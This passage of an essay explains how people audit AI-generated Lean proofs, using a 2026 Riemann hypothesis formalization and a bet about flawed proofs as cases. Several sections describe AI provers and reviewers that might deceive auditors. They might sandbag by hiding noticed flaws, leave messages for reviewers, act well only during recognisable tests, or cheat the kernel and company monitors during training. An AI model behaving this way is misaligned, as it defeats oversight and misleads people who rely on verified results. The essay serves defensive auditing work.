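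Comparator offers much less protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, because it then checks the definition's name, type and axioms but not its meaning. The developers' page, *comparator*, gives the example of a challenge to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A prover could fill in the hypothesis itself as the answer and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The developers therefore want a further reviewer, possibly a human, to check every solution that fills in a definition.

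### Writing the statement twice

Independent re-formalization lets an auditor avoid trusting definitions that a prover wrote for its own theorem. A second party, who has seen only the informal claim, writes another version of the statement with different definitions. If somebody can derive this second version from the prover's version in Lean, the auditor can make the second version the challenge and ignore the prover's. The prover's definitions then appear only inside a proof, where the kernel checks everything that depends on them.

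An AI system can write this connecting proof, even the system that wrote the original, because the kernel will check it. If the prover's theorem was secretly too weak, the connecting proof will be about as hard as proving the missing part of the real theorem. Prolonged difficulty with a translation that should be routine is therefore a warning, and the point where the proof gets stuck often shows how the two versions differ.

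The second party has to be independent enough not to share the first's misunderstandings. Miller's and Ilin's projects both misread the same Mathlib symbol, so if one team had checked the other's definitions, they would have agreed on a wrong one. The second party also works from the author's prose, which a dishonest author could make ambiguous, so it is safer to work from a standard textbook when one states the same claim.

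### Testing a definition

Besides reading a definition, auditors can check it by trying to prove things that should be true of it. The intended examples should satisfy it, well-known consequences should follow from it, and objects that don't belong should fail it. People tend to forget the last check. Under Miller's first definition of a weak solution, every changing distribution of particles qualified, so asking for a proof that some particular distribution was not a solution would have exposed the mistake at once.

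The auditor should choose the tests after the prover submits the definitions. A prover with advance access to the tests can write a definition that passes them but is wrong elsewhere.

Some sets of tests are conclusive, because only one object can pass them all. Mathlib's zeta function is a case of this. mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, a contribution to the library from years before Alpöge's proof, established two facts about it. The function is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1, and whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, it equals the usual infinite sum:

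1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Two differentiable functions that agree on part of a connected region agree on all of it, by a standard theorem of complex analysis. The complex plane without the point 1 is connected, so the zeta function is the only function there with both properties. A reviewer who trusts the kernel and can read those two theorems therefore knows that Mathlib's definition is right everywhere except possibly at s = 1, however complicated the definition is.

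### Leaving the proofs to the kernel

Prove2Me applies the same division of labor to very large projects. People audit the goals and definitions, and nobody reads the proofs. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes it as open-source software, built by outside collaborators, that helps AI agents choose the most useful next step in a long research project. Anthropic credits it with making the Fermat formalization possible.

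In that project Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, far more than any team could review, but the goal fits on one line. An audit of goals and definitions suits Fermat's Last Theorem particularly well because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If a goal used new definitions, reviewers would also have to check that the agents didn't change those definitions after people approved them.

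### The Riemann hypothesis as the strong case

The verification of Alpöge's proof in November 2026 combined most of these measures, and it started from an unusually good position because the formal statement was older than the proof. The contributor who proved the two facts about the zeta function had also added the hypothesis, "just for fun", before anyone had a proof to protect. In the current version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A suspicious reader would ask whether these exceptions remove anything important. The negative even numbers are the "trivial zeros", which the hypothesis has always left out. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean has to assign it one, and the exception prevents that arbitrary value from mattering. It also removes the only point where the two facts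 leave any doubt about the definition.

People had also used the surrounding definitions for other work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reports that the same project includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Wrong definitions of the functions involved would probably have caused problems in that proof.

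*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks run at MIT on the day of the release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) followed a day later, when the slower checks had finished. Together they cover most of what a dishonest author could have tried.

| Possible deception | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
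| Altering Mathlib | Compare 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Proving a different statement | Match the theorem to a file that imports only Mathlib, with Comparator and with con-leche | Same statement |
| Assuming something unproved | List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Running malicious code during compilation | Check an exported copy that contains no programs | Accepted |
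| Exploiting a fault in the kernel | Run nanoda, con-leche, lean4lean and others | Accepted |

The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. Lean4lean hit its default limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict because they could not handle one kind of recursive type in the proof, so Sutherland used a development version of con-leche that could. According to the communities' statement, con-ron also examined the proof, and both programs are formally verified relative to set theory.

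According to Xataka, MIT also rebuilt the project in isolation and got a byte-for-byte identical result, which rules out a build that works only on the author's machine. For a similar reason, the Lean community asks people who claim a proof to publish it as a project. The project's files fix the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, so anyone can compile the same thing.

Sutherland went one step further and tested whether the proof could yield statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news article. Such a derivation is a strong test because the equivalent statement may not involve the zeta function at all. One well-known example, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is an inequality for every positive whole number n:

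σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A reader can check what every symbol means without knowing complex analysis. If someone derived this inequality from Alpöge's theorem, the result would not depend on Mathlib's definition of zeta, because the zeta function would appear only in the proof.

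An auditor who assumed the author was dishonest would worry that Sutherland ran the MIT checks with Claude Code, a programming agent that uses the same family of models as the prover. A deceptive Claude could in principle have misreported a result. But the results do not depend on Sutherland's log alone. Sutherland published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks. Dozens of other people also compiled the library without relying on that log.

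None of this required Alpöge to be honest, or even to understand the proof. Head Topics reports that he admits the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not fully grasp. The remaining doubt is mostly about a fault that every checker might share, which is also easier to investigate now that the proof is shorter. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. It keeps the five main theorems and has also passed independent checks.

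### When the prover writes the definitions

A sequel to the Riemann proof shows how quickly an audit can get harder. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize the zeta function to larger number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the formalization compiles and relies on exactly three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it cites. If an axiom were slightly stronger than the published version, it might be false, and the kernel would accept everything that followed from it.

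Axiom Math disclosed these axioms, and there are only three. A theorem that needs many new definitions gives the auditor far more to compare. The company's formalization of the Stacks Project, a large open reference work on algebraic geometry, is close to an extreme case. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is nearly as long as Alpöge's original Riemann proof, but that proof has five main theorems, all stated in terms that Mathlib already had. The Stacks Project's definitions and results refer to each other, and a later author may want to use any of them.

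Axiom Math hopes that other people and other AI agents will build on this library. If an early definition lacks a condition, every later theorem that uses it will inherit the problem. Comparator would not catch this, because the challenge file would import the same faulty definition. But a library that many people use gets tested in ways that a single proof does not. A mathematician who tries to prove something familiar from a faulty definition may find that the proof fails or is suspiciously easy.

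Ideally, outsiders would write all the new definitions before the prover starts. This is slow work, since the *Annals* team needed ten months to write the statements for 50 papers. For a difficult research theorem, auditors will often have to accept the prover's definitions and test them, or have a second party formalize only the few that the result depends on most.

Testing is also weaker for new concepts. Mathematicians have studied the zeta function since the eighteenth century, so auditors can compare a definition of it with many known facts. A concept that an AI system introduced last month may have no known consequences except those in the system's own paper, and a dishonest author would choose those as well as the definition. Auditors can still ask for examples and non-examples, and can require the author to derive at least one consequence that can be stated in older terms. If a new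 theory has no such consequence, it is hard to say what a correct definition would be, and calling the result "verified" adds little to the author's own account of it.

### Reviewers that are also AI systems

With this much to read, auditors will rely on AI reviewers. A reviewer might sandbag by not reporting a flaw it has noticed, or it might miss a flaw because it makes the same mistakes as the prover. A model that misunderstands a Mathlib convention when it writes a definition will probably misunderstand it when it reads one, so a second copy of the same model adds little independent checking.

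To guard against a dishonest author, auditors can use reviewer models from different developers, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. They can remove comments and informative names from the files, so that a reassuring label does not influence the verdict and the prover cannot leave messages for the reviewer. They can also plant altered definitions among the real ones to see whether the reviewer reports them. The altered definitions should come from the same project, perhaps with one condition removed, because a reviewer may recognize an artificial test and behave well only during it. Even then, a reviewer that was protecting one particular flaw could report all the planted ones and omit that one.

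An audit is safer if a reviewer's report of no flaws doesn't count as approval. Such a report proves nothing, whereas a reviewer that finds a flaw can often prove it, for example with an object that satisfies the definition but shouldn't. So a person can choose a test and ask the AI system to prove in Lean that the definition passes it, instead of asking whether the definition looks right. No reviewer, honest or not, could have proved that a fair coin toss meets the conditions of the faulty FormalSLT theorem, and that failure would have led someone to recheck the statement.

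If a system sandbags on tests of this kind, it leaves a task unfinished, which people can see. It cannot produce a false approval unless it also gets the kernel to accept an invalid proof. The approach depends on people choosing good tests, and a lazy or overloaded auditor who lets the AI system choose them loses most of the benefit. An honest system will also fail some hard tests, so auditors will spend time on false alarms.

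### A bet on the next year

In September 2026 two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether a flawed proof will get past audits like these. Max, who has a background in cybersecurity and about eight years' experience with formal methods, thinks one will. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, disagrees. The loser will give the money to a charity the winner chooses.

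Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the Lean community's forum.
- The proof turns out to be flawed, because it is subtly misspecified or because it exploits a weakness in Lean.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover this.

Max argues that companies will put a great deal of money into training AI systems on mathematics with automatic checking, because it is an excellent training ground. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and Max sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. Max wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the recent kernel faults while cheating in training rather than in a deliberate search. A model that has learned to get past both the kernel and a company's monitors would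 probably be good at fooling people too. Max also doubts, given the history of computer security, that anyone will find every weakness in advance.

Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects more faults in Lean, expects AI systems to find them, and doesn't trust developers to prevent cheating. But he argues that any proof from a dishonest prover still has to pass through an exported file that contains no running code. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it from many angles, and a proof built to deceive one program tends to look strange when examined with another. For instance, when the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" is rewritten as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean's inner workings also has to use distinctive commands, which a text search can often find.

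This is a good argument about exploits, at least for proofs of moderate size. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and concedes that the analysis helps little with misformalization. A missing condition in a definition uses no distinctive commands and looks normal however it is examined. Max would probably have the best chance of winning with a theorem that needs many new definitions. The terms do not require an outsider to write the challenge file, so such a proof could easily pass Comparator.

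The July "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture is the closest precedent, and it supports Thomas's position more than Max's. Gopinathan needed three days to isolate the fault, but Max accepts that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. Max predicts that the cheating in a future proof will be harder to detect.

The bet runs until September 2027. Alpöge's proof meets every condition except the one about a flaw, since it is AI-generated, has passed Comparator and has had far more expert attention than the terms require. But the result will be a poor measure of how well audits detect deception, whoever wins. An honest misformalization that took three days to find would count for Max, and Thomas would win if a system hid a flaw so well that nobody found it by the deadline.
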